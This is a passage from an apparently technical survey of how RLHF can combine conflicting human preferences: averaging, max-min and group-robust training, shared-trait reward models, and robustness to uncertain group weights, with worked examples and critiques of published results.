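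The gated rule works only if the developer knows which reward to put first. Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and put first the one that moves the model least, measured by KL divergence per token. Training on brevity moved the smaller model 12 times as far as training on correctness, and the larger one about 4 times as far. Correctness moved the model least in every setting they tried, because the starting model almost never took the shortcuts.

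A more common shortcut might escape it. If a model already writes lists 8% of the time, making it always write them requires a divergence of only about log(1/0.08), or 2.5, for the whole answer. Over a few hundred tokens, that is far less divergence per token than any of the correctness runs produced on mathematics.

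## When people want different things

Many of the things people ask a chatbot have no right answer, unlike school mathematics problems. When annotators want different things, the choice between averaging and max-min determines who gets what they want. A developer needs to know how much the average user loses when training protects the group that fares worst.

### Why annotators disagree

Most disagreement between annotators isn't error, according to *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024). The study examined two datasets of people's choices between chatbot responses. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. In 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

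The researchers read samples of these disagreements and tagged each with one or more causes. These were the most common:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
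| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one case, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53, and neither length is a mistake.

Errors still played a part in up to a quarter of the cases, and not all the other causes were conflicts of value. When a prompt is unclear, annotators may want the same thing but read the request differently, and asking the user to clarify could resolve the disagreement. Disputes about length are real differences in taste, but an answer that is too long rarely harms anyone. The moral argument for protecting the worst-off applies better to disagreements about safety and refusals, which were common in only one of the two datasets.

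Ordinary reward models hide most of this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2 after merging each pair's labels by majority vote. It scored its preferred response 1.57 points above the other when annotators agreed and 1.22 points above when they disagreed. When they disagreed most sharply, the gap was 1.34. A policy trained on these scores would learn to favor one response almost as strongly on contested questions as on uncontested ones.

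### Merging the ratings or keeping them

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. About three people scored each response from 1 to 5 on toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. The raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases, but this figure overstates the conflict because it counts a rating of "agree" and one of "strongly agree" as a disagreement.

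Some differences followed demographic lines. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the scale. But people in the same group also disagreed a great deal. Agreement about toxicity within groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A reward model for "women" or "conservatives" would therefore still be an average over people who disagree.

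The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' answers before and after.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All of them | −0.242 |
| The mean for each response, rounded | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

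Taking the mean did almost as well as keeping every rating, which gives the model about three times as much data. The mean also beat the majority vote, and since both leave one rating per response, the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that a dissenting rating changes the mean. Ratings of 2, 2 and 5 have a mean of 3 but a majority rating of 2. Keeping only the responses with full agreement probably did badly because it left only about 15% of them to learn from.

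This is evidence that averaging works better than discarding minority opinions, but it doesn't compare averaging with max-min. Ali and colleagues didn't report worst-group scores for the five methods. They also measured success by one judge's view of toxicity, although their participants disagreed about toxicity.

### What pooling does to a minority

Suppose 20% of the comparisons come from a minority that picks y1 over y2 90% of the time, and the rest come from a majority that picks y1 10% of the time. A reward model fitted to all the comparisons predicts that people will pick y1 26% of the time, which is 16 percentage points from the majority's rate and 64 from the minority's. In general, with two groups, the pooled prediction differs from a group's rate by 1 − s times the gap between the groups, where s is that group's share of the data. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference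 Averaging* (2026) treats this as unfairness in the training procedure, because a group's influence depends on how much data it supplied.

Chakraborty and colleagues build their impossibility theorem on this calculation. They assume that each reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, which lets them turn a distance between choice probabilities into a distance between feature weights. The KL penalty makes the training objective curve downwards around its best policy, so a policy trained on the wrong feature weights loses value in proportion to the square of that distance. The group's loss, compared with a policy trained only for that group, is therefore at least

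C × [ε(1 − s)]²

where ε measures how distinctive the group's choices are and C depends on the features and the KL penalty. The published theorem omits the square, which makes the bound larger than the proof supports. For a group with 20% of the data and an ε of 0.2, the published bound is 0.16C, but the proof supports only about 0.026C.

Even the corrected bound compares the pooled policy with one made for a single group. If two groups have different best policies, no shared policy, including the max-min policy, can meet that standard for both. The theorem shows that pooling leaves minorities worse off, but not how much of that loss max-min would remove.

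### Finding the groups and training for them

Max-min needs a reward model for each group, but developers often don't know which annotator belongs to which group. Chakraborty and colleagues start with a chosen number of reward models and assign each annotator to the model that gives their choices the highest probability. They refit each model to its annotators and repeat both steps until the assignments stop changing. In their tests, this sorted every annotator correctly after four rounds. But GPT-4 simulated the annotators, 60 at a time, with half given one instruction and half given its opposite, such as preferring answers for a schoolchild or for a PhD student. Real people who disagree within their own groups would be harder to sort.

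In the first experiment, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for an 80% majority that liked positive reviews and a 20% minority that liked short ones. Training on one pooled reward model made the reviews very positive but longer than the minority wanted. Max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. The paper shows these results in charts, without exact scores.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. When the two groups were the same size, the pooled reward model predicted their choices about reading level with 67% and 70% accuracy. With ten majority users for every minority user, its accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than chance.

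The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging on behalf of each group, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. The averages count both groups equally.

| Subject of disagreement | Max-min: average | Max-min: worse group | Pooled, equal groups: average | Pooled, equal groups: worse group | Pooled, 10 to 1: average | Pooled, 10 to 1: worse group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
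| Reading level | 58.8% | 57.5% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 50.1% | 45.1% |
| Length | 55.3% | 54.5% | 53.9% | 53.7% | 50.0% | 46.0% |
| Friendliness | 56.7% | 55.6% | 54.2% | 52.6% | 50.5% | 45.0% |

Max-min did better on both measures every time, with no apparent downside to protecting the worse-off group, but the comparison is too favorable to it. Its reward models seem to have been trained on groups of equal size, so the fairer comparison is in the middle columns, where the gaps are small. With only 50 test prompts, chance alone could move each group's win rate by about seven points.

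The experiment also has no policy trained on the average of the two separate reward models. Max-min's advantage over pooling could come from modelling the groups separately, which averaging the two models would also do. The results therefore don't show what is lost by using max-min instead of averaging.

### Giving more weight to groups with higher losses

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-case idea without reward models. They train the policy directly on people's choices, as Rafailov and colleagues do, and try to minimise the largest training loss of any group. A group's loss is high when the policy's implied scores make the group's actual choices improbable. Each prompt states which group the user belongs to, so the policy can learn a different answer for each group. The groups then compete mainly over how much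 weight each gets in training, because a group with little data or unusual preferences is harder to learn.

At each step, the algorithm draws one comparison from the pooled data and multiplies the weight of the group it came from by

exp(a × loss / s)

where a is a step size and s is the group's share of the data. It then rescales the weights to sum to one and updates the policy, with a larger step if the group's weight is high. Dividing by s makes up for the fact that comparisons from small groups come up less often. The weights depend on accumulated losses, so a persistent gap has a growing effect. If two equally large groups kept losses of 0.9 and 0.5, a step size of 0.01 would give the first group about 88% of the weight after 500 steps.

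Comparing losses instead of rewards means that it doesn't matter where zero lies on each group's scale, because the loss depends only on differences between a group's scores. But a high loss need not mean that the policy serves a group badly. Even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.67 for a group whose members split 60 to 40 on every pair, compared with 0.10 for a group whose members split 98 to 2. The algorithm could therefore keep raising the first group's weight when there is nothing left to learn about it.

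Ramesh and colleagues tested training that prioritizes the worst-performing groups, using opinion data from different countries. Compared with ordinary training, it improved results for those groups and narrowed the gaps between groups. They acknowledge that this objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they explore a compromise between worst-group and average performance.

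Their method shares the abbreviation GRPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated algorithm that standardises rewards within a batch of answers. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) argue that this standardisation also favours dominant preferences, because it treats rewards from different kinds of users as interchangeable. They instead compare each reward with past rewards from the same preference group, and report faster training and higher rewards.

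### Minorities with too little data

Max-min can protect a group only if that group's reward model is accurate, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that the reward model for a small group often isn't. When they repeated the film-review experiment with different group sizes, the minority needed a share of about 20% before max-min brought it close to parity with the majority. This is because the error bound for a separately trained reward model shrinks with the square root of the amount of data from the group. A group with 1% of the comparisons has a bound about ten times as wide as one reward model fitted to the whole dataset would have.

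Their remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that groups care about the same few traits to different degrees. The reward for group u is

r_u(x, y) = w_u1 f_1(x, y) + … + w_uK f_K(x, y)

where f_1 to f_K score the shared traits and the w's are the group's own weights. Everyone's comparisons help to train the trait scores, so the minority's data only has to determine K weights. The method then trains the policy by max-min as before.

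Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on film reviews and school mathematics. In mathematics, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred short solutions and the minority preferred elaborate, step-by-step ones. The table shows the minority's average score. Max-min training on the groups' true rewards would have given the minority 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics.

| Minority's share | Reviews: separate models | Reviews: shared traits | Mathematics: separate models | Mathematics: shared traits |
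|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

The largest gain was in mathematics at a 5% share, where shared traits raised the minority's win rate against answers from the true-reward policy from 4.9% to 25.3%. But at shares of 15% and 20%, separate models did better. This may be because traits learned mostly from others fit a group's preferences less well than a model trained on its own data, once it has enough. The main results give no average or majority score, so they don't show whether the minority's gains made results worse for anyone else.

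In *Projection Optimization*, Xiong and Singh (2025) also describe groups by the weights they put on shared objectives, and look for a policy every group would accept. Suppose one group gives helpfulness 80% of the weight and harmlessness 20%, another does the reverse, and each wants a total of at least 5. A policy scoring 7 on helpfulness and 3 on harmlessness gives the groups 6.2 and 3.8, so the second group would reject it. A policy scoring 5 on both objectives satisfies both groups. Their algorithm approaches such a policy through a series of ordinary weighted averages, changing the weights at each step according to which requirements the current policy misses.

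### Can entropy identify the worst-off group?

Mukherjee and colleagues also use a lemma to identify the group with the lowest average reward under the max-min policy as the one whose own optimal policy has the highest entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability across responses. With three possible responses, it is zero if the policy always gives the same one and log 3, or about 1.10, if all three are equally likely.

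The idea has some intuitive appeal, because a group with a flat optimal policy scores the available responses almost alike, so training can't raise its score much. In the running example with β = 2, B's optimal policy is flatter than A's (entropy of about 0.44, compared with about 0.23), and B's best score is indeed lower.

But the lemma can't hold in general, because adding a constant to a group's scores changes its average reward without changing its optimal policy. Suppose B's scores all rise by 10, to 10, 18 and 14. B's optimal policy still has the higher entropy. The max-min policy is now A's optimal policy, which gives A an average of 9.65 and B 10.24. A is the worst-off group, but according to the lemma it should be B. The lemma would first need a rule for setting the zero point of each group's scores.

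The lemma matters for the paper's estimate of how much data max-min needs. In that estimate, the extra data needed to identify the worst-off group grows with the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ is the entropy gap between that group and the next, so halving the gap multiplies the extra data by about 16. In the original example, however, the max-min policy gives A and B the same average of 4.32, so there is no single worst-off group to identify.

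### Adjusting the weights during training

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, compare averaging with the minimum directly and propose a rule between them. In their setting, each group keeps its preference data private and sends the developer only its scores for the model's answers. APPA keeps a running record h of each group's average score, with 80% of the weight on the old record and 20% on the latest result. A group's weight is then proportional to

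exp((1 − h)/0.1)

If two groups have records of 0.70 and 0.80, the first gets about 73% of the weight and the second 27%. No group's weight falls to zero. When the groups' scores are almost equal, the method goes back to a plain average.

The full rule puts these weights into a version of Park and colleagues' formula with positive exponents, which favour high scores. This effect is small because the scores and weights all lie between 0 and 1, so the result behaves much like a weighted average. The rule protects lagging groups through its changing weights.

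The researchers trained three small models on two opinion surveys, one comparing countries and the other comparing demographic groups in the United States. In one task, a model ranked the possible answers to a question from most to least popular, using the same ranking for every group. Its score for each group, from 0 to 1, measured how well that ranking matched the group's own. Each cell below gives the average score across groups, followed by the worst group's score.

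| Survey and model | Average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Countries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| US groups, Gemma-2-2B | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US groups, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
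| US groups, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

Protecting the worst-off group can lower the average score, by an amount that varies a lot. Compared with averaging, taking the minimum raised the worst group's score in all six cases, and in three of them it also raised the average score slightly. With Llama on the country survey, however, it raised the worst group's score by 0.014 and lowered the average by 0.075. APPA beat averaging on both measures in five cases, and in the sixth it raised the worst group's score by 0.006 and lowered the average by 0.015. In two cases, taking the minimum gave the worst group a higher score than APPA did.

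The minimum was less reliable in a second task, where the models predicted what share of people would choose each answer. On the country survey, the worst group scored 0.808 with Gemma and 0.801 with Llama under the minimum, slightly below the 0.812 and 0.802 under averaging. APPA raised the worst group's scores to 0.843 and 0.834. Its average scores were also higher, at 0.861 and 0.848 compared with 0.839 and 0.826 under averaging. But with the smallest model on the US survey, APPA's average score was only 0.780, compared with 0.823 for the minimum.

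Training only on the lowest score can fail the worst-off group because it discards useful information in the other groups' scores. On the country survey, the worst group's score in the second task was usually within 0.03 of the average. The groups evidently wanted similar predictions, so learning from all of them helped each one. This would help less if the groups had opposite preferences.

None of the three rules guaranteed that reinforcement learning would help the worst group. In the ranking task on the US survey, the worst group scored 0.318 with Gemma and 0.239 with Qwen before reinforcement learning, and lower afterwards under every rule. The published scores have no error ranges, so gaps this small may be chance. The scores also measure agreement with a separate model's predictions of each group's opinions, which the researchers used for both training and testing. If that model misjudges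 a small group, a higher worst-group score doesn't necessarily mean that the group's members are better off.

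## When the weights are uncertain

In the running example, y1 has the highest average if A's weight is above 4/9, or about 44%, and y2 has the highest if it is below. A developer who puts A's weight at 50%, give or take ten points, can't be sure which answer to train for. Unrestricted max-min avoids this problem because it doesn't use the estimate. A developer can also keep the estimate and guard only against plausible errors in it.

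### Where weights come from

A common choice is to weight each group by its share of the people the system will serve. Developers rarely know that share, so they often use the group's share of the annotators or the data instead. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data*, distinguish the two shares for federated learning, in which many devices or institutions train a shared model without handing over their raw data. The mix of people who use the finished model is unknown and may differ from the mix in the training data. If A's group supplied 70% of the comparisons but makes up half of the users, weights taken from the data give that group 20 percentage points too much weight.

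When nobody recorded who belongs to which group, the developer has to infer the groups from people's choices. The number of clusters then matters as well as their sizes. If every cluster gets equal weight, splitting A's users into two similar clusters raises their combined weight from 1/2 to 2/3.

Anonymous choices may not even determine the sizes. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* shows that they only set limits on how many people have each response as their favourite. People whose favourite is y1 pick it over any alternative, so their share can't exceed the lowest share of choices that y1 gets in any pair. Suppose 60% of users rank the responses as A does, 40% rank them as B does, and everyone picks consistently. Then 60% choose y1 over y2, 60% choose y1 over y3, and 60% choose y3 over y2. The choices would be exactly the same if 20% ranked y1 > y3 > y2, 40% ranked y3 > y1 > y2, and 40% ranked y2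 > y1 > y3. The share who favour y1 could therefore be anything from 20% to 60%. In the paper's test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the upper limits averaged 18.9%, although the true shares must average 5%.

If the sources are experts or AI judges, the weights usually represent how credible each one is. Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos suggest learning the weights from past performance where there is a record of it, but that record may be a poor guide to new kinds of questions.

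In *Learning from Both Experts and Data*, Besson, Le Pennec and Allassonnière (2019) calculate a credibility weight, so nobody has to judge it. They combine an expert's estimate of how often the symptoms of a rare disease occur together with a few patient records. Their method considers only distributions that are close enough to the observed frequencies for sampling error to explain the difference, and picks the one closest to the expert's. For suitable distance measures, the result is a weighted average of the expert's estimate and the observed frequencies, and the expert's weight is the margin of sampling error divided by the gap between the two. With a margin of 0.2 and a gap of 0.5, the expert gets 40% of the weight. If more records cut the margin to 0.05 and the gap stays the same, the expert's weight falls to 10%. The method works because the expert and the records both describe how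 often the symptoms occur together.

A mistaken unit has much the same effect as a mistaken weight. Suppose sources A and B each have a weight of one half, but a point from B might be worth anything from two-thirds of a point from A to one and a half. The average then ranks policies as if A's weight were between 0.6, at the low end of that range, and 0.4, at the high end.

### How big a group is and how much it should count

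Suppose a survey finds that 40% of users belong to B's group. Someone who thinks every user should count equally would give B a weight of 0.4. Someone who thinks the two communities should have an equal say would give it 0.5, and someone who thinks B's users are unusually vulnerable might give it 0.6. A larger survey could correct the 40% figure, but it would not help to choose among these three views.

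People who disagree about the weights may not need to resolve their disagreement. The first person gives A a weight of 0.6 and the second gives it 0.5, but y1 has the highest average either way. Only the third, who gives A 0.4, would train for y2. Before trying to settle a dispute about weights, it makes sense to check whether it changes the best policy.

A good worst-case result also means something different under each kind of uncertainty. If the weights are population shares, one set is correct, and a policy that does well across the plausible range will do well at the correct one. If the weights express moral views, there may be no correct set. Doing well across the range is then a reason to choose the policy on grounds of fairness or compromise, because people with different views could accept it.

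### What a wrong weight costs

Let w_i be the right weights and ŵ_i the estimates. Write π_est for the best policy under the estimates, π_right for the best policy under the right weights, and d_i for v_i(π_right) − v_i(π_est), the amount by which source i's average is higher under π_right. Using the wrong policy costs

w_1 d_1 + … + w_K d_K

Since π_est is the best policy under the estimated weights, ŵ_1 d_1 + … + ŵ_K d_K can't be positive. Subtracting it from the cost therefore can't make the cost smaller:

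cost ≤ (w_1 − ŵ_1) d_1 + … + (w_K − ŵ_K) d_K

If each source's scores span a range of at most R, each d_i lies between −R and R, so

cost ≤ R × (|w_1 − ŵ_1| + … + |w_K − ŵ_K|)

A KL penalty in training doesn't change the result, because the same term appears in both sums and cancels. *A Unified Framework for Fair and Personalized Decentralized Learning under Communication Constraints* (2026) uses a similar step for losses between 0 and 1. A weighted average of such losses changes by no more than the total change in the weights, so a guarantee proved for a fine grid of weights nearly holds for all the weights between grid points.

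In the running example R is 10. If the developer gives A a weight of 0.5 and the right weight is 0.4, the errors for A and B add up to 0.2 and the bound is 2 points. The actual loss is 0.8 points, because the developer chooses y1, which averages 4 at the right weights, while y2 averages 4.8. The bound can't be improved in general. Suppose A scored two responses at 10 and 0 and B scored them at 0 and 10, so that equal weights produced a tie. If the right weights were 0.49 for A and 0.51 for B, a developer who chose the first response would lose 0.2 points, which is equal to the bound.

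When the weights are population shares, sampling error alone usually does little harm. A random sample of 1,000 users estimates the share of a group near 50% to within about three percentage points, which limits the loss to roughly 0.6 points on this scale. Errors from sampling the wrong people can be much larger, and a bigger sample drawn the same way won't reduce them.

However, the bound covers only the weighted average. Near a weight of 4/9, a tiny error in the weight can switch the policy from y2 to y1. The weighted average barely changes, but B's average falls from 8 to 0.

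### The worst case over plausible weights

Instead of trusting one estimate, the developer can write down a set W of plausible weights and value each policy by its lowest weighted average over that set:

min over w in W of w_1 v_1(π) + … + w_K v_K(π)

*Agnostic Federated Learning* (2019) defines the same kind of objective for training losses, where W contains either all possible sets of weights or a chosen subset. This kind of objective becomes ordinary averaging when W contains only one set of weights, and policy-level max-min when W contains all of them.

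Suppose A's weight lies between 0.45 and 0.6. The average for y1 is ten times A's weight, so it is at least 4.5. The average for y2 can fall to 3.2, and y3 always gets 4. Mixing y2 into the policy doesn't help, because at a weight of 0.45 y2 averages only 4.4, less than y1's 4.5. The robust policy is therefore to answer y1 every time, which guarantees a value of 4.5.

If A's weight can be as low as 0.4, the guarantee for y1 drops to 4, and the best policy is again the full max-min lottery, which answers y1 with probability 4/9 and y2 with probability 5/9. Its expected reward is 4.44 under both A and B, so its weighted average is 4.44 whatever the weights are.

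This follows from how the best average that any policy can reach changes with A's weight, w. It falls along y2's line, 8(1 − w), until w = 4/9, then rises along y1's line, 10w. By the minimax theorem, the guaranteed value is the minimum of this best average over the plausible range. A range from 0.4 to 0.6 includes 4/9, so an opponent limited to that range can lower the guaranteed value as far as one who may choose any weights. If the range is instead 0.45 to 0.6, the minimum is at w = 0.45, where y1 is the only best response, so hedging has no benefit.

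As the range widens, the guarantee falls smoothly from 4.5 to 4.44, but the policy changes abruptly. Moving the lower limit from 0.45 to 0.44 raises B's average from 0 to 4.44. A KL penalty prevents this jump. With β = 2, the worst-case weight for A is 0.45 in the narrower range and about 0.42 in the wider one, so the probability of y1 falls from 36.6% to 31.7%.

The range can come from data if the weights are population shares. Suppose half of a random sample of users belong to A's group. With 200 people in the sample, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 57%, which includes 4/9, so the developer should use the lottery. With 1,000 people it runs from 47% to 53%, so the developer should train for y1. The choice changes at about 310 people. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes the general pattern, in which the robust problem turns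 into ordinary optimisation of an average when the plausible set shrinks to the truth as data accumulates. A range that comes from differing moral views does not tend to shrink in this way.

Limiting the weights also prevents the most extreme results of max-min's absolute priority. In the earlier example with a thousand models, one model's loss of a tenth of a point outweighed gains of 96 points under each of the others. That happens only if the opponent can put more than 99.8% of the weight on that one model. If the limit is below that, the choice reverses.

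Each source's reward model may be wrong, as well as the weights. Liu, Li and colleagues guard against both problems. They surround each source's data with its own set of plausible distributions, larger where there is less data, then optimise for the worst combination of distributions from these sets and weights between sources. They argue that a sensible size for one large set around a barycentre is hard to choose, because a single radius has to cover every kind of error. With separate sets, though, if each of ten independent sets has a 95% chance of containing the truth, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%. When the sources are very similar, one generously sized set may cover them all, so the paper's guarantee uses whichever calculation, for separate sets or a single set, gives the higher probability.

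A reward version of this idea would lower each source's average by a margin for error before finding the worst weights. But a poorly measured source would then look worse off and get more protection, so the policy would rely more on its scores because they were less reliable. For example, if B's average had a margin of one point and A's had none, unrestricted max-min would lower the probability of y1 from 4/9 to 7/18.

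### A charge for leaving the estimate

A fixed range treats a weight of 0.45 as entirely plausible and 0.44 as impossible. A gentler rule lets the opponent choose any weights q but charges for moving away from the estimate ŵ:

min over q of q_1 v_1(π) + … + q_K v_K(π) + η KL(q ‖ ŵ)

The earlier derivation of the soft minimum carries over, with each source's average v_i(π) in place of its score for one response. The policy's value is therefore

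−η log [ŵ_1 exp(−v_1(π)/η) + … + ŵ_K exp(−v_K(π)/η)]

With equal estimated weights and no KL penalty on the policy, this soft minimum over the sources' averages gives these results. The policy answers y2 whenever it doesn't answer y1.

| η | Probability of y1 | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 44.4% | 4.44 | 4.44 |
| 2 | 46.9% | 4.69 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 56.8% | 5.68 | 3.45 |
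| 20 | 69.2% | 6.92 | 2.46 |
| 45 or more | 100% | 10 | 0 |

This rule never uses y3, whereas the response-level soft minimum ranks y3 first when η is below about 12. As long as the policy mixes y1 and y2, the opponent settles on a weight of 4/9 for A, because at any other weight one of those two answers would have a higher average than the other and the policy would use it more. At 4/9, both have a higher average than y3.

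The charge makes the policy much less sensitive to the estimate. If the estimate of A's weight rises from 0.44 to 0.45, plain averaging switches from always answering y2 to always answering y1. With η = 10, the probability of y1 rises only from 43% to 46%. However, η is harder to choose than a range, because a survey can provide an interval for a group's share but not the number of reward points to charge per unit of KL divergence.

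### A Bayesian uses only the mean

A Bayesian developer describes the uncertainty with a probability distribution over weights and maximises expected value. As with an uncertain reward, only the mean matters:

expected value = E[w_1] v_1(π) + … + E[w_K] v_K(π)

If A's weight is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, its mean is 0.5 and the developer trains for y1. A developer who is certain that the weight is 0.5 does the same, and so does one who thinks it is either 0 or 1 with equal probability.

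If the weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, always answering y1 has a weighted average between 4 and 6, and an expected value of 5. The max-min lottery is worth 4.44 at every weight, so choosing it raises the worst case by 0.44 points but lowers the expected value by 0.56. A Bayesian would also see little point in more research, because learning the exact weight before training would raise the expected value only from 5 to about 5.09.

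This is a strong argument when the uncertain weight is a population share. Developers usually have some evidence about how common each group is, and the range of plausible shares is rarely wide enough to justify considering only the worst case. The argument is weaker for moral weights because it requires probabilities for moral views, and people who disagree about how much B should count may also disagree about those probabilities. It also ignores how the value is divided between the groups. B's users get nothing from y1 at any weight in the range, and a Bayesian who objects to that has to change the objective to account for it.

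### Experts who disagree

Economists have studied sets of weights as a way to use conflicting advice. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2011), in *Aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, consider someone deciding whether to join a business venture that will fail if the world warms by 3–4 °C. Suppose nine experts put the probability of an event at 0.4 and one puts it at 0.1. A cautious person who treats the whole range from 0.1 to 0.4 as plausible ignores how many experts gave each estimate, since the range would be the same if nine had said 0.1 and one had said 0.4. A set of weights can take those numbers into account. If the lone expert's weight lies between 5% and 20%, the plausible probabilities run from 0.34 to 0.385 in the original case and from 0.115 to 0.16 in the reversed one.

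The experts may be unsure too. In the model, each expert has a set of probabilities and values an option by its lowest expected utility over that set, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. The decision maker takes the lowest weighted average of the experts' valuations, using the weights in the set W. Crès and colleagues prove that this gives the same answer as collecting every expert's probabilities, forming all the weighted averages that W allows, and applying the worst-case rule to those averages. The decision maker therefore needs only one number from each expert for each option. Each weight can be read as the probability that the expert is the one with access to the truth.

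To justify the rule, they look for an axiom stronger than unanimity. Suppose expert 1 thinks state 1 is at least as likely as state 2, expert 2 thinks the reverse, and neither will say more than that. Someone who always adopts the higher of the experts' two cautious valuations never goes against a unanimous opinion, but ends up acting as if each state had a probability of exactly one half, even though neither expert gave a precise probability.

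Their axiom, Expert Uncertainty Aversion, rules this out. If every expert values an option at least as highly as a particular weighted average of their valuations of some other options, the decision maker must too. The reverse need not hold. Suppose expert 1 is sure of state 1 and expert 2 is sure of state 2. One bet pays 1 in state 1, and another pays 1 in state 2. Each expert values one bet at 1 and the other at 0, for an average of one half. The decision maker may value both at 0, because either could lose. Crès and colleagues prove that the axiom holds exactly when some set of weights W represents the decision maker's choices.

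Hill (2012), in *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, derives the same rule from conditions that look weaker. The method must work for any opinions the experts might hold, and the value it gives an option must depend only on the experts' valuations of that option. With at least three possible states, adding unanimity is enough to derive the rule. With only two, the midpoint between the lowest and highest valuations also meets these conditions. A second theorem covers rules that assign a penalty to each choice of weights instead of fixing a set of weights, and the KL penalty above is one it allows.

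These results support using a restricted worst case when the sources are rival estimates of the same target. In them, the experts and the decision maker share one utility function and differ only about probabilities, so their valuations have a common zero and unit. A and B meet that condition if they disagree about whether blunt advice will improve the user's presentation, but not if they want different things. The theorems also don't determine the size of W. Crès and colleagues note that it reflects what the decision maker knows about the experts and how much the decision maker dislikes uncertainty, so two people with the same information could choose different sets.

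### When an opponent can change the weights at every step

When one decision affects the next, as in a long conversation or a course of medical treatment, the opponent could either fix the weights at the start or choose new ones at every step. Suppose a policy's first answer scores 10 under A and 0 under B, and its second answer scores the reverse. If A's weight is fixed somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the total is always 10. An opponent who can change the weight will use 0.4 for the first answer and 0.6 for the second, which reduces the total to 8. Another policy whose answers score 4.5 under both sources has a total of 9 in either case, so it is worse than the first policy if the weights are fixed but better if they can change.

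Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sequential Decisions from Multiple Sources via Group-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, released in February and since revised, let the weights change. A Markov decision process describes a series of decisions in which each action earns a reward and affects the next state. Here the sources could be hospitals, where the same treatment may have different results. Each combination of a patient's state and a treatment is a mixture of shared features, and each hospital has its own estimate of the reward and the next state that go with each feature. The opponent picks new weights over the hospitals for every feature at every stage. The value of a feature at a given stage is then

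min over hospitals k of (reward in k + expected value of the next stage in k)

The value of a treatment is the average over its features. The algorithm starts at the last stage and works backwards, choosing the treatment with the highest value in each state.

Letting the weights change is useful mainly because it allows this backward calculation. The worst case from any stage onwards then depends only on the current state, whereas with weights fixed at the start, the stages couldn't be solved separately. Changing weights also make the policy more cautious, because the opponent can combine the worst features of each real hospital into one that doesn't exist. Since the real hospitals are among the opponent's options, the worst-case result is still a lower limit on how the policy performs in each of them. Changing weights make sense if a patient may move between hospitals during treatment, but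 a user's tastes seldom change from A's to B's during a conversation.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar choice for an opponent who alters a reward model's parameters. The opponent can choose new parameters for each answer, which is more conservative, or one set for a whole group of answers, which requires solving for all the answers jointly. With a shared set, if training measures each answer's reward against the group's mean, these relative rewards add up to zero whatever the parameters are, so guarding against the lowest possible sum gives no training signal.

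Xu and colleagues assume that nobody can experiment on patients, so the algorithm learns from existing records. It gives an extra penalty to treatments that appear rarely in any source's data. In one simulation, an action was poor in one of four sources and good in the others, and each source had only ten records of it. Without the penalty, adding more data on the other actions eventually stopped helping, because chance could make the rare action look good in the one source where it was poor. With a large enough penalty, the error kept falling, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

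The source with the fewest records determines the guarantee, because part of the error bound shrinks only with the square root of that source's number of records. A hospital with 100 records therefore limits the guarantee even if the others have 10,000 each. Pooling it with similar hospitals that have 900 records in total would cut this part of the bound by a factor of about three, but would add a term for the differences between the pooled hospitals.

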